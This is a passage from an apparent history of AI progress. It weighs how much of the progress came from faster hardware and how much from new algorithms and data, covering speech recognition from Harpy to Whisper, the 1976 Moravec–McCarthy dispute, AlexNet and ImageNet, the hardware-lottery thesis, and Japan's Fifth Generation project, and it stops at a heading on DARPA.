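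Harpy needed 28 million instructions to process each second of speech, less than a tenth of what the targets allowed. It ran on a PDP-10. The KA10 model executed only about 0.4 million instructions a second, about 250 times slower than the 100 MIPS machine Newell's group had assumed. At that speed, a three-second question took about three and a half minutes. Harpy reached the target accuracy without the faster machine because a better search made most of the expected computation unnecessary.

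Systems that used more computation than Harpy did worse. HWIM, from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, used 500 million instructions per second of speech and misunderstood 56% of its test sentences. A system from the System Development Corporation used 92 million and misunderstood 76%. Comparing these two with Harpy is unfair, since their grammars allowed an average of 196 and 105 words at each point and Harpy's allowed 33. But Hearsay-II, a successor to Hearsay-I, worked on the same task as Harpy, used three times the computation and made nearly twice as many errors.

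Erman and colleagues attribute part of Harpy's accuracy to its low demand for computation. Because the search needed little computation, Harpy could keep doubtful routes open instead of discarding the right one early. Test runs also needed less computation, so its builders could debug and tune it more than their competitors could tune their own systems. This is the effect of experiment compute described earlier, though here the gain came from an algorithm rather than a new computer.

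Harpy also gives a clear result on the slow-run test. Its answers were right but came too late, so it needed only a faster processor to do the same task live. Reddy reports that a colleague soon had a version running faster than real time on several tasks, using an experimental computer with many processors. Another version kept the network in slower storage outside main memory and ran on a small PDP-11 with about the same speed and accuracy as the original.

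Faster computers alone could not have extended Harpy to unrestricted speech. Even with strings of digits, its error rate rose from 2% to 7% when it used one set of sound patterns for 20 speakers instead of adjusting to each. Its network also grew rapidly with the vocabulary and grammar. Erman and colleagues made a hardware claim when they mentioned the falling cost of memory and processing as one answer to this growth. But for free dictation, somebody would still have had to write a grammar of everything a person might say.

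### Learning from recordings

Statistical recognition avoided the need for such a grammar. Baker had used it in Dragon, and Fred Jelinek's group at IBM developed it in parallel. Given a sound, the recognizer multiplies how likely somebody is to say certain words by how likely those words are to produce that sound, and looks for the words with the largest product. IBM's statistical translation program, which came out of the speech work, used the same rule with a French sentence in place of the sound.

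To estimate the second factor, the program measures the sound every 10 milliseconds. It assumes that the speaker passes through a series of states, each corresponding to part of a speech sound and tending to produce certain measurements. This method is called a *hidden Markov model*. The states are "hidden" because the program has only the measurements, and "Markov" means that the chance of each possible next state depends only on the present one.

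Suppose the word "no" has two states, N and O, and each has an even chance of lasting for another measurement. N produces a hum with probability 0.8 and a vowel-like sound with probability 0.2. O produces a hum with probability 0.1 and a vowel-like sound with probability 0.9. The speaker starts in N, and the program detects a hum, another hum and then a vowel-like sound. If the speaker moved from N to O just before the vowel-like sound, the probability of this sequence is 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.144. If the speaker moved one measurement earlier, it is 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.018. The later change is eight times as likely. The program can do the same calculation for other words to find which word fits the sound best.

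A long sentence has an enormous number of possible routes. But because the next step depends only on the present state, the program needs to keep only the best route into each state, and beam search then removes most of the remaining routes.

The program also estimates the probabilities itself. It starts with rough values and improves them by going through the recordings repeatedly, much as the translation program learned to match words. A person must supply a transcript but does not have to mark where each sound begins and ends, so researchers could improve the model by adding recordings instead of linguistic rules.

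The first factor comes from counts of word sequences, as in the translation program. "Two", "to" and "too" sound alike, but the counts make "two" the most likely in "I have two dogs". Huang and colleagues recall that this was controversial because linguists knew that no human language works this way, and many AI researchers doubted that anything so simple could represent grammar and meaning. They reply that the model was only an approximation, never a theory of language, and that designers could add states for any earlier information that mattered. The word counts gave a machine a crude version of the expectations that, in Pierce's view, required a native speaker's intelligence.

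When government funding resumed in 1984, the National Bureau of Standards began to supply common recordings and scoring rules. These let laboratories compare their programs directly, which also addressed Pierce's complaint about bad science. In 1987 Kai-Fu Lee, a student of Reddy's, combined hidden Markov models with beam search in Sphinx, a program trained on many different voices. In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy calls it the first system to recognize continuous speech accurately from a large vocabulary, whoever was speaking.

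### Dictation on personal computers

By the late 1980s, the main methods for dictation existed. James Baker and his wife Janet had founded Dragon Systems in 1982 to sell dictation systems, and IBM was working on an office dictation system that could recognize up to 20,000 words. Dragon's first dictation product for personal computers, DragonDictate, came out in 1990. It cost $9,000 and required a pause after every word. In 1997 the company released NaturallySpeaking, which accepted continuous speech at 100 words a minute once the user had trained it. It cost $695 at first and ran on a home computer with a 133-megahertz Pentium processor and 32 megabytes of memory.

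Dragon's NaturallySpeaking took 15 years to develop, according to Huang and colleagues. The company aimed throughout for the best recognition that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. Its programs were no more accurate than other people's, and it worked on simplifying known algorithms to get more accuracy from a given amount of computation. The account is more credible because Baker, one of its three authors, was a founder of Dragon and might have liked to claim more invention for the company.

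A typical personal computer executed roughly 10 million instructions a second in 1990, and a 133-megahertz Pentium roughly 200 million. With enough memory, the older machine could have run the 1997 program about 20 times more slowly, taking 20 minutes to turn a minute of dictation into text. That might be fast enough for transcribing a recorded speech, but people who dictate need to see their words and correct them. Processor speed therefore determined when this product appeared. The case comes close to "needed and enough", although Dragon kept improving its software while it waited, so the method that eventually worked was not entirely the same.

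In 1976 Reddy predicted a $20,000 system for connected speech within ten years. Such a system took about twice as long to arrive and cost a small fraction of that amount. *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* (Price, 1998) found that the programs were fast and accurate enough for many uses but still much worse than people, and that even a little background noise could cause severe errors.

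### Deep networks and the second try

Until about 2010, most recognizers measured how well a sound fitted each state by comparing it with a set of bell curves. Researchers then used deep neural networks, which have many layers of simple units, for this step and left the rest of the system much as it was. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and ten co-authors pooled the results of four research groups. On one test of recorded telephone conversations, with 309 hours of training speech, the new method reduced the share of wrong words from 23.6% to 16.1%. The old method still got 17.1% of words wrong after training on about 2,000 hours. On Google's voice input the error rate fell from 16.0% to 12.3%, even though the older system had learned from more data.

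Several groups had already combined small neural networks with hidden Markov models around 1990. Hinton and his co-authors wrote that neither the hardware nor the learning methods of that time could train networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and that networks with a single layer did not outperform bell curves by enough to replace them. In later talks Hinton said that computers had been millions of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small, and that researchers had also chosen poor starting values and the wrong type of unit.

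A rough calculation partly supports the claim about computers. The network for the telephone conversations had about 45 million parameters, and 309 hours of speech contain 1.1 × 10⁸ measurements. At six operations per parameter for each measurement, ten passes through the data take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The fastest supercomputers of 1990 performed a few billion FLOP per second and would have needed about three years. By 2002, a hundred ordinary computers performing a billion FLOP per second each could have finished in five weeks. Slow hardware is a good explanation for the idea's failure in 1990 but a weaker one for the years after 2000, when few people in the field thought neural networks were worth that much computing.

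Running the network also took a lot of computation. At 100 measurements a second, processing each second of speech took 9 billion FLOP. A 1997 home computer that performed 100 million FLOP per second would have needed a minute and a half for each second of speech, so NaturallySpeaking could not have used this method even if Dragon had known about it.

In a 2014 retrospective, Huang and colleagues name statistical learning as the most important driving force behind progress in speech recognition, "supported by the availability of computing infrastructure and massive training data". They write that the computers of 1976 were adequate only for highly constrained tasks, and that the fastest one available for routine speech research had 4 megabytes of memory. By 2014 researchers had a million times more computing power for training, but the basic algorithms for learning and searching "have not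 changed substantially in 40 years".

The three authors do not put a percentage on any of these contributions, and their last remark is somewhat at odds with the large improvement they credit to deep networks. They had also helped develop the older methods, so they had some reason to see the later history as those methods maturing on better machines. Still, the new networks matched the old systems with 309 hours of data instead of 2,000, which points to a real change of method, although they needed far more computation.

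### Recognition on a phone

In 2014 most phones sent speech to a remote server for recognition. Huang and colleagues found this surprising, because they thought a smartphone probably had enough processing power and memory to do the work itself. Their claim that the hardware was sufficient held up. In 2019 Google gave its Pixel phones an 80-megabyte recognizer that worked without a connection. Phones had become faster in the meantime, but Google also needed a more compact method. In its older design, the network of possible word sequences alone took up nearly 2 gigabytes, while the new design used a single neural network to turn sound directly into letters.

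Training data grew even faster. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings, mostly from the internet. Its versions range from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, and the smaller ones run on phones. In May 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia released Parakeet, a 600-million-parameter model that got about 6% of words wrong on a public set of English tests. The same year, Apple gave outside developers access to a recognizer that runs on the phone, and Meta released models for more than 1,600 languages. In February 2026 the French company Mistral published a 4-billion-parameter model that transcribes people as they speak. According to Spicer, by 2017 neural networks had reached human-level performance, an error rate of about 5%, though accents and less common languages remained difficult. Noise and several people talking at once still cause errors too.

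The smallest version of Whisper needs roughly 1.5 billion FLOP for each second of speech. On the same 1997 home computer, it would have run about 15 times too slowly for live dictation, but it could have transcribed half an hour of speech overnight. Training it on that computer would have been infeasible, and nobody then had the 680,000 hours of transcribed speech used to train it.

Pierce's claim about intelligence was too strong. NaturallySpeaking and the early neural systems transcribed speech without anything like a native speaker's understanding. He also overlooked the limits of the hardware. A KA10 was about 500 times slower than the Pentium that NaturallySpeaking needed, so even someone who knew the right method could not have sold a dictation machine in 1969.

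His account of how people listen has lasted better. Recognizers improved as they got better at predicting what a speaker was likely to say, first using word counts and later using neural networks trained on enormous numbers of transcripts. These predictions can also cause errors. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of the Whisper transcripts they examined contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and that these were more common for speakers who paused for longer.

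## Computer vision and estimates based on the brain

In 1976, the year Harpy met its targets on a PDP-10, Hans Moravec concluded that the PDP-10 was about a million times too slow for artificial intelligence. Moravec was a Stanford graduate student trying to make a computer judge distances from pairs of pictures. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he called the shortage of computing power "a major distorting influence" and a reason for the field's disappointing progress. His adviser, John McCarthy, replied within weeks. Both men gave figures, so later events can settle much of their disagreement.

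### A million times too slow

Moravec treated what a person sees as a picture of a million points, because the optic nerve has about a million fibres. Nerve cells near the retina perform simple operations on this picture, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surrounding points, which makes edges stand out. He assumed that the visual part of the brain computes as intensively as the retina and is a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one operation. At ten pictures a second, he therefore estimated that human vision performs 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second, each on a whole picture.

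A PDP-10 running carefully written code took 160 seconds to perform one such operation, so the brain was 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times as fast. Moravec then reduced the factor to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

He also made a second calculation that didn't involve vision. He assumed that the nervous system has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10¹³ changes a second. By a similar measure, a PDP-10 could make at most about 10⁷, so the brain was again ahead by a factor of millions. The agreement between the two calculations is less impressive than it looks, because both assume that nearly all the brain's cells do useful work.

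Moravec estimated that in 1976 about $1,000 would buy the parts for a computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, and that a million of these computers would match a brain. He expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so a million of them would cost $1 million in total by 1986. Much of the essay describes how to connect so many processors. In a later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he pointed out that the largest scientific computers were already about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, though they cost around $10 million.

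Moravec compared AI to aviation. The designer of an aeroplane with a weak engine has to get everything right, but with enough power "a shingle will fly", and engineers can improve the wings once they have something in the air. Faster computers would likewise let AI researchers compare methods by experiment instead of working everything out in advance. This part of his argument is about computing power for experiments, and it allows for new methods. But he also wrote that "known brute force solutions" already existed for most AI problems and lacked only a machine to run on.

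### McCarthy's reply

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a note of about a page, McCarthy saw "no guarantee" that the ideas of the day could produce human-level intelligence or vision "with even a billion times the present processing power", a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also claimed that "present computers well enough programmed" could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's million-fold increase. These statements are compatible, since a fast computer might help people discover a program that a slow one could also run.

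McCarthy called the remark about known brute force solutions "simply false" and proposed testing it by running such a solution slowly on existing computers. If processing a picture takes 1,000 operations, and each takes 160 seconds on a PDP-10, the whole picture would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A newer model, the KL-10, would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his research, so McCarthy argued that he should have been able to demonstrate a solution if he knew one.

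He could not have, because he had calculated only how many operations were needed, not which ones. McCarthy was plainly right on this point. Researchers could name the first few operations, such as finding edges, but nobody could have listed the thousand needed to recognize a dog on a sofa in a picture.

His test was still a little unfair. The PDP-10's main memory held 9.4 million bits, and a single picture of a million points at 8 bits each would nearly fill it. A researcher who waits 44 hours for each result can also process only about 200 pictures a year, far too few to find out which of a thousand operations need changing.

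### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec kept revising his estimate, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) lists the changes. His first figure for the brain, in the early 1970s, was about 10¹² operations a second. In the mid-1980s he started again from the retina, where biologists knew what the cells did and programmers had written code to do something similar. (Engineers would later copy the retina's circuits directly in silicon.) *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the calculation in its final form:

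1. The retina reports on edges and movement at a million places about ten times a second, which makes 10⁷ detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

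The third step is much weaker than the other two. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by number of neurons rather than volume and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Even the neuron count was uncertain. His 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would bring the total down to 10¹².

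Other people's methods gave higher totals. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into roughly 10⁸ columns of neurons with 10¹⁴ links between them. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, matching the brain would take 10¹⁶ instructions a second. Sandberg also doubted that the retina, a thin and highly specialised sheet of cells, could stand in for the dense tissue of the cortex. Moravec replied that evolution can use the same material for one large neuron or two small ones, so volume is the better guide to computing power. He admitted that the retina might do more or less computing per cubic millimetre than the rest of the brain.

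The estimates therefore run from 10¹² to 10¹⁶. This ten-thousand-fold disagreement matters less to a forecast when computers improve exponentially. Computing power grows by a factor of 10,000 in about 13 years if it doubles every year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, and in about 27 years at the older pace of a doubling every two years.

Moravec used the chess machine Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue's special chips at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so almost any result of the match would have fitted the estimate.

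### A graphics card at Moravec's price

By 1998 Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second) before 2030, and he thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and performs up to about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. After inflation, $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $1,950 by then, so the card reached the forecast speed at close to his price about five years early. This comparison is somewhat generous to Moravec, because shops often charged more than the list price, the card needs a computer around it, and it reaches full speed only when it can run thousands of simple calculations at once, whereas his MIPS figures described general-purpose machines.

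Moravec's forecast for memory failed. He assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections and calculated that a brain-like computer would need 100 million megabytes. He noted that this was one megabyte per MIPS, the ratio computers had kept throughout their history, and he expected that ratio to continue. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 of the memory he specified.

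Matching the brain's estimated speed did not by itself produce intelligence. BlueGene/L, the supercomputer in dynomight's calculation about GPT-2, passed Moravec's estimate for the brain by 2005, but computers of that time could not reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. Moravec had allowed for this gap in 1998, writing that nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, and that AI would have to wait until computing power was cheap. This is reasonable economics, but it makes the claim that hardware holds AI back hard to refute, because failures on expensive computers no longer count against it.

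### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that AI had not improved along with computers because AI researchers never got the faster machines. General computing power grew a hundred-thousand-fold from 1960 to 1990, but in his account the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because budgets fell as fast as computer prices.

AI laboratories of the 1950s had some of the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704. In the 1960s they bought medium-sized machines for a few million dollars. They used PDP-10s throughout the 1970s, then moved to $100,000 Vax computers in the early 1980s and later to $10,000 Sun workstations. Each provided about 1 MIPS. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer did too. Budgets could fall no further, so researchers began to get more computing power as chips improved. Individual programs could use 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

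The power of researchers' machines was not quite so flat. Moravec credits the 704 with "a good fraction of a MIPS", which is generous for a machine that did some 12,000 additions a second, and the KA10 model of the PDP-10 managed only about 0.4 MIPS. Still, the power of researchers' machines clearly grew far more slowly than the power money could buy.

Moravec's strongest evidence was a list of what vision programs could do at each computer speed. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line in live video. At 10 MIPS it could track a patch with a complicated pattern, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road, as robot vans were doing in the 1990s. He estimated that finding solid objects in a cluttered scene would take 10,000 MIPS, because existing programs took about an hour to do it at 10 MIPS. Those programs passed the slow-run test McCarthy set in 1976, though for a much narrower task than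 human vision.

Programming methods changed as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were tuned by hand for efficiency. By 100 MIPS, programs had so many settings that a learning procedure adjusted them better than programmers could. In the late 1980s, for example, programs for reading print relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. When computers passed 100 MIPS, trainable programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

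The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections in the same commentary. First, Hanson argued that many AI researchers had avoided the fields where progress had kept pace with processors, such as chess, speech and image analysis, because those fields looked limited by computing power. They had instead chosen problems that they thought were limited by knowledge, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster processors to help there. Second, Hanson asked whether dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers would speed up progress, as Moravec's argument seemed to imply.

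Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100 MIPS computer, computing power per dollar doubles every year, and human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS. The researchers get the hardware in year 20. If half of them lose their jobs and the others get computers twice as fast, the hardware is ready in year 19. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14. But Moravec thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time, because much of the progress depended on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He thus conceded that computing power might set the pace only if enough people were trying enough ideas.

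He also thought McCarthy was partly to blame for the shortage. He thought the main reason was money, but that McCarthy and others had also taught generations of students that they did not need bigger machines. If he was right, the claim that existing hardware was sufficient had helped to keep it inadequate, much as claims that hardware was holding back translation had led to spending on memory.

### A million labelled pictures

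The method that transformed image recognition in 2012, the *convolutional neural network*, was already old. It processes a picture with small filters, each a grid of adjustable numbers that covers a few pixels at a time. The computer slides each filter across the whole picture and records how strongly each spot matches its pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. A second layer of filters detects patterns in the output of the first, such as corners, and later layers respond to larger, more complicated shapes. Because each filter is applied everywhere, the network does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner of the frame.

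Kunihiko Fukushima described an early convolutional neural network around 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained one with *backpropagation*, a procedure that works backwards from the error in the answer to calculate how each number in the network should change. Banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but the networks did poorly on larger and more complex pictures.

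Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li set out in 2007 to collect pictures of every kind of object that people commonly encounter. A mentor told her that she had "taken this idea way too far". She took the categories from a database of English words, and her team searched the web for candidate pictures. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to check them. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people all over the world do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures in the finished collection, ImageNet.

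Li turned part of the collection into an annual contest, with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test picture and failed if none was right. The 2010 winner failed on 28.2% of the pictures, and the 2011 winner was only slightly better.

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which had eight layers and 60 million parameters and was trained for five to six days on two GTX 580s, video game graphics cards that cost about $500 each. The runner-up, a team called ISI, combined several classifiers that relied on hand-designed image features, according to ImageNet's list of results (2012).

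The winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had also trained on the full ImageNet collection. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's own pictures gave 16.4%. A single network trained on those pictures had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the next-best entry's.

### What each ingredient contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much several features of their design reduced the error rate. The table gives each reduction in percentage points, with either five guesses or one allowed. The first five rows come from tests on a slightly different version of the contest from the last two.

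| Feature | Five guesses | One guess |
|---|---|---|
| A second GPU, allowing twice as many filters in most layers | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Scaling down units whose neighbours respond strongly | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Letting neighbouring summary regions overlap | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Averaging the answers for ten versions of each test picture | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Varying the colours of the training pictures | not given | over 1 |
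| Averaging five networks instead of using one | 1.8 | not given |
| Training first on 15 million pictures, with one more layer | 1.6 | not given |

Each of these effects is much smaller than the gap between AlexNet and the runner-up. If the effects are additive, a single network without the first three features would have failed on about 21% of the pictures and still won by a wide margin.

Other changes made training possible. In older networks, each unit's output followed an S-shaped curve that flattened out at both ends, where adjusting the parameters had little effect and learning became very slow. AlexNet's units output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. In a test on a small network, these units reached the same accuracy on the training pictures six times faster than the old ones. At that rate, training AlexNet with the old units would have taken more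 than a month instead of six days, and its designers wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks that way.

A network with 60 million parameters can also memorise its training pictures instead of learning what they have in common. To prevent this, the team trained on randomly chosen patches of each picture and their mirror images. They also used *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step so that units don't rely too heavily on one another. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it required more computing power. When either measure was left out, the network memorised far more, but the paper gives no error rates for those trials.

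Entrants to the contest in 2010 and 2011 had the same kind of training set as AlexNet but barely improved on earlier work, which suggests that the pictures were not enough without the network. AlexNet would also have done little without so many pictures. LeCun's 1998 document reader had seven layers, one fewer than AlexNet, but only 60,000 parameters, and a network a thousand times as large would have memorised the collections that existed then. Google researchers later trained networks on up to 300 million pictures and found that accuracy on several tasks kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pictures.

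The final training run took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The fastest supercomputers of 1990 would have needed about five years. ASCI Red, the fastest of 1997, could in principle have finished in five days, as quickly as the two graphics cards, but it cost about $50 million. GPUs therefore made an already possible computation affordable. They also let researchers repeat it many times, which they needed to do to adjust filters, layers and training rates by experiment. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, later found that pictures only 128 pixels across were good enough to identify the best designs, and that tests on them ran about ten times faster than at the usual size.

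In a prologue and epilogue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the networks of the 1980s had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and they called Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient". In the original paper, they had written that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". By 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three, but in the epilogue they gave part of the credit to deeper networks and "a host of technical advances", so faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would not have been enough.

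### The hardware lottery

AlexNet's success raises doubts about trying to separate hardware from algorithms. Neural networks went from looking like a bad idea in 2005 to a good one in 2012, partly because a chip for video games happened to suit them. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, wrote that an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds "because it is suited to the available software and hardware" and not because it is better than the alternatives.

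Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor can carry out any sequence of complicated instructions, but it has to fetch its data through a narrow channel from memory, and the multiplications soon overload it, while a GPU does them in parallel. Researchers had pointed out in the early 1980s that neural networks needed hardware of this kind, but no mass market existed to pay for it until people wanted better graphics in games. Hooker calls the intervening years "the lost decades". She illustrates the difference with a Google project of 2012 that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. (The later team's own paper speaks of three such machines, which hardly spoils the contrast.)

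Programming languages also contributed to the delay. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, which were well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this convenience partly explains why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long.

She says almost nothing about data in her account of the lost decades. She attributes the delay "in large part" to unsuitable hardware, while AlexNet's designers credited the ImageNet dataset at least as much. Google trained a network with many layers on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, so her claim that this "simply wasn't possible" doesn't hold for anyone who could pay for enough of them.

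AlexNet's design shows the hardware lottery more clearly. Each graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half the filters on each card and let the halves exchange information only at certain layers. In every training run, the filters on one card specialised in colour, while those on the other mostly did not respond to it. A card with more memory would have led to a different algorithm. Because the hardware shaped the method, it makes little sense to ask how much of the result was due to the method alone.

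Hooker was concerned about the future. Designing a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, so manufacturers built chips for ideas that already made money. She gives the example of capsule networks, which were designed to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together and which way it is facing. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, which suit a different pattern of calculation. They might have overtaken convolutional networks on suitable hardware, or they might have been a worse idea. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on a chip that nobody built. This is the main difficulty with her thesis, because supporters of any failed method can blame the hardware.

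Some later writers think researchers have more control than the word "lottery" suggests. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for new types of chip before the chips are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's warning to the transformer, whose dominance might be crowding out text diffusion, a method that drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it. But in 2025 the start-up Inception Labs released a diffusion model that wrote more than 1,000 word-pieces a second on ordinary Nvidia GPUs, which weakens this example.

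Hooker also doubted in 2020 that making neural networks larger would keep producing worthwhile gains, and compared trying to reach human intelligence this way to building a ladder to the moon. Yet the best AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks running on the kind of chips she worried about. These networks have been far more successful than she expected, though that doesn't show that other approaches would have failed.

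### Scoring the 1976 dispute

McCarthy's doubt about a billion-fold increase can now be checked. A billion KA10s would execute about 4 × 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and supercomputers passed that rate between 2005 and 2008. No vision program with hand-designed operations approached human performance on any of them. Lack of access to these machines doesn't explain this, because a good desktop computer could do in about a day what such a machine did in a second, and researchers would gladly have waited a day for human-level vision. In the 2010 contest, after 34 more years of work, programs using hand-designed features still failed on more than a quarter of the pictures.

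His sufficiency claim is harder to judge. AlexNet needs about 1.4 billion operations to classify one picture. A KA10 would take about an hour at one operation per instruction, or several hours if each operation took several instructions, which is still far less than the 44 hours in McCarthy's test. AlexNet's parameters would not fit in the PDP-10's memory, but if each took one byte, the computer could read them from disc in little more than a minute at the rate Moravec gives for his laboratory's equipment. Google's MobileNetV2, published in 2018, is more accurate than AlexNet and has only 3.4 million parameters, about three times what the memory could hold. A PDP-10 with the right program could therefore have named the objects in a photograph overnight. Naming objects is only part of human vision, and no comparable calculation shows that a PDP-10 could have had human-level intelligence.

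The same computer would have taken about 37,000 years to train AlexNet. McCarthy seems to have expected the right program to come from theoretical insight, and Moravec recalls him joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Instead, backpropagation found the program by adjusting 60 million numbers over 90 passes through the training pictures. The old computer was therefore nearly powerful enough to run the finished program, but far too slow to find it through training. McCarthy had conceded that the shortest path might include a million-fold increase in computing power, and this proved more accurate than the rest of his reply.

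Moravec was right that AI was desperately short of computing power and that more of it would change how people did research. His estimate for a $1,000 machine was remarkably good, but his first timetable was too optimistic. He expected a million dollars to buy about 10¹² operations a second by 1986. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a machine that exceeded 10¹³ for about six million dollars, a record low price, so the target came within reach nearly twenty years late. He was also wrong that the solutions were already known, and in 1998 he still thought that other designs were much better than neural networks for controlling robots. When Moravec mentioned the advantages of nerve cells in evolution in 1976, McCarthy took it as an argument for neural networks and called it fallacious.

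Neither man's 1976 text mentions a collection of labelled pictures. Moravec thought processor speed was missing and McCarthy thought ideas were, but both wrote as though a person would supply the program's knowledge of what things look like. At the size AlexNet used, the contest's training pictures take up about 1.9 × 10¹² bits, enough to fill the memory of 200,000 PDP-10s. Hardly any of them could have existed in digital form in 1976. People first had to own digital cameras and put their photographs on the web, and Li had to find a way to pay strangers around the world to label them.

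Moravec came closer in 1998. He predicted that large computers at a factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, would "process large training sets under careful human supervision" and that the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot. This is a good description of how companies now produce AI models, though he underestimated the computing power the factory would need. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would have taken a computer 1,000 times as powerful as an RTX 5090 more than six years.

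## Computers built for a single task

AlexNet's designers used chips developed for video games. Governments and companies have also paid for computers designed for one kind of AI, as the US Air Force did with its photographic disc for translation. The case for each machine was that ordinary computers ran some method too slowly or too expensively, and that a purpose-built one would make the ability practical. Such claims are easier to check than most, because the builders had to write down what the machine would do.

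### Japan's inference machines

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Its planners expected future computers to work mainly by *logical inference*, drawing conclusions from stored facts and rules. For example, a program with a rule about grandmothers can infer that Anna is Carl's grandmother if it knows that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father. Computers of the time made about 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second. The planners wanted at least 100 million, from about 1,000 processors working in parallel. They expected these machines to converse in ordinary language and to translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

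The project cost 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The engineers built several parallel inference machines. An evaluator in the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* put the machines' speed at about 100 million inferences a second and judged that the project had more than reached its "original bold performance" goal, although the inference steps counted might not have been quite the same as those in the plan.

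The hardware therefore arrived roughly as specified, and it was useful for some work, such as settling open questions in algebra about whether certain kinds of multiplication table exist. But as KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* notes, the project did not produce the computer that people had imagined, which would understand language and "translate effortlessly". Somebody still had to write the facts and rules, and a machine that made 100 million inferences a second still needed a way to select the useful ones. Bar-Hillel had described both difficulties in 1960. The special processors also had trouble competing with ordinary ones, which manufacturers sold in far larger numbers and improved every year.

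### DARPA's figures for seeing, hearing and planning

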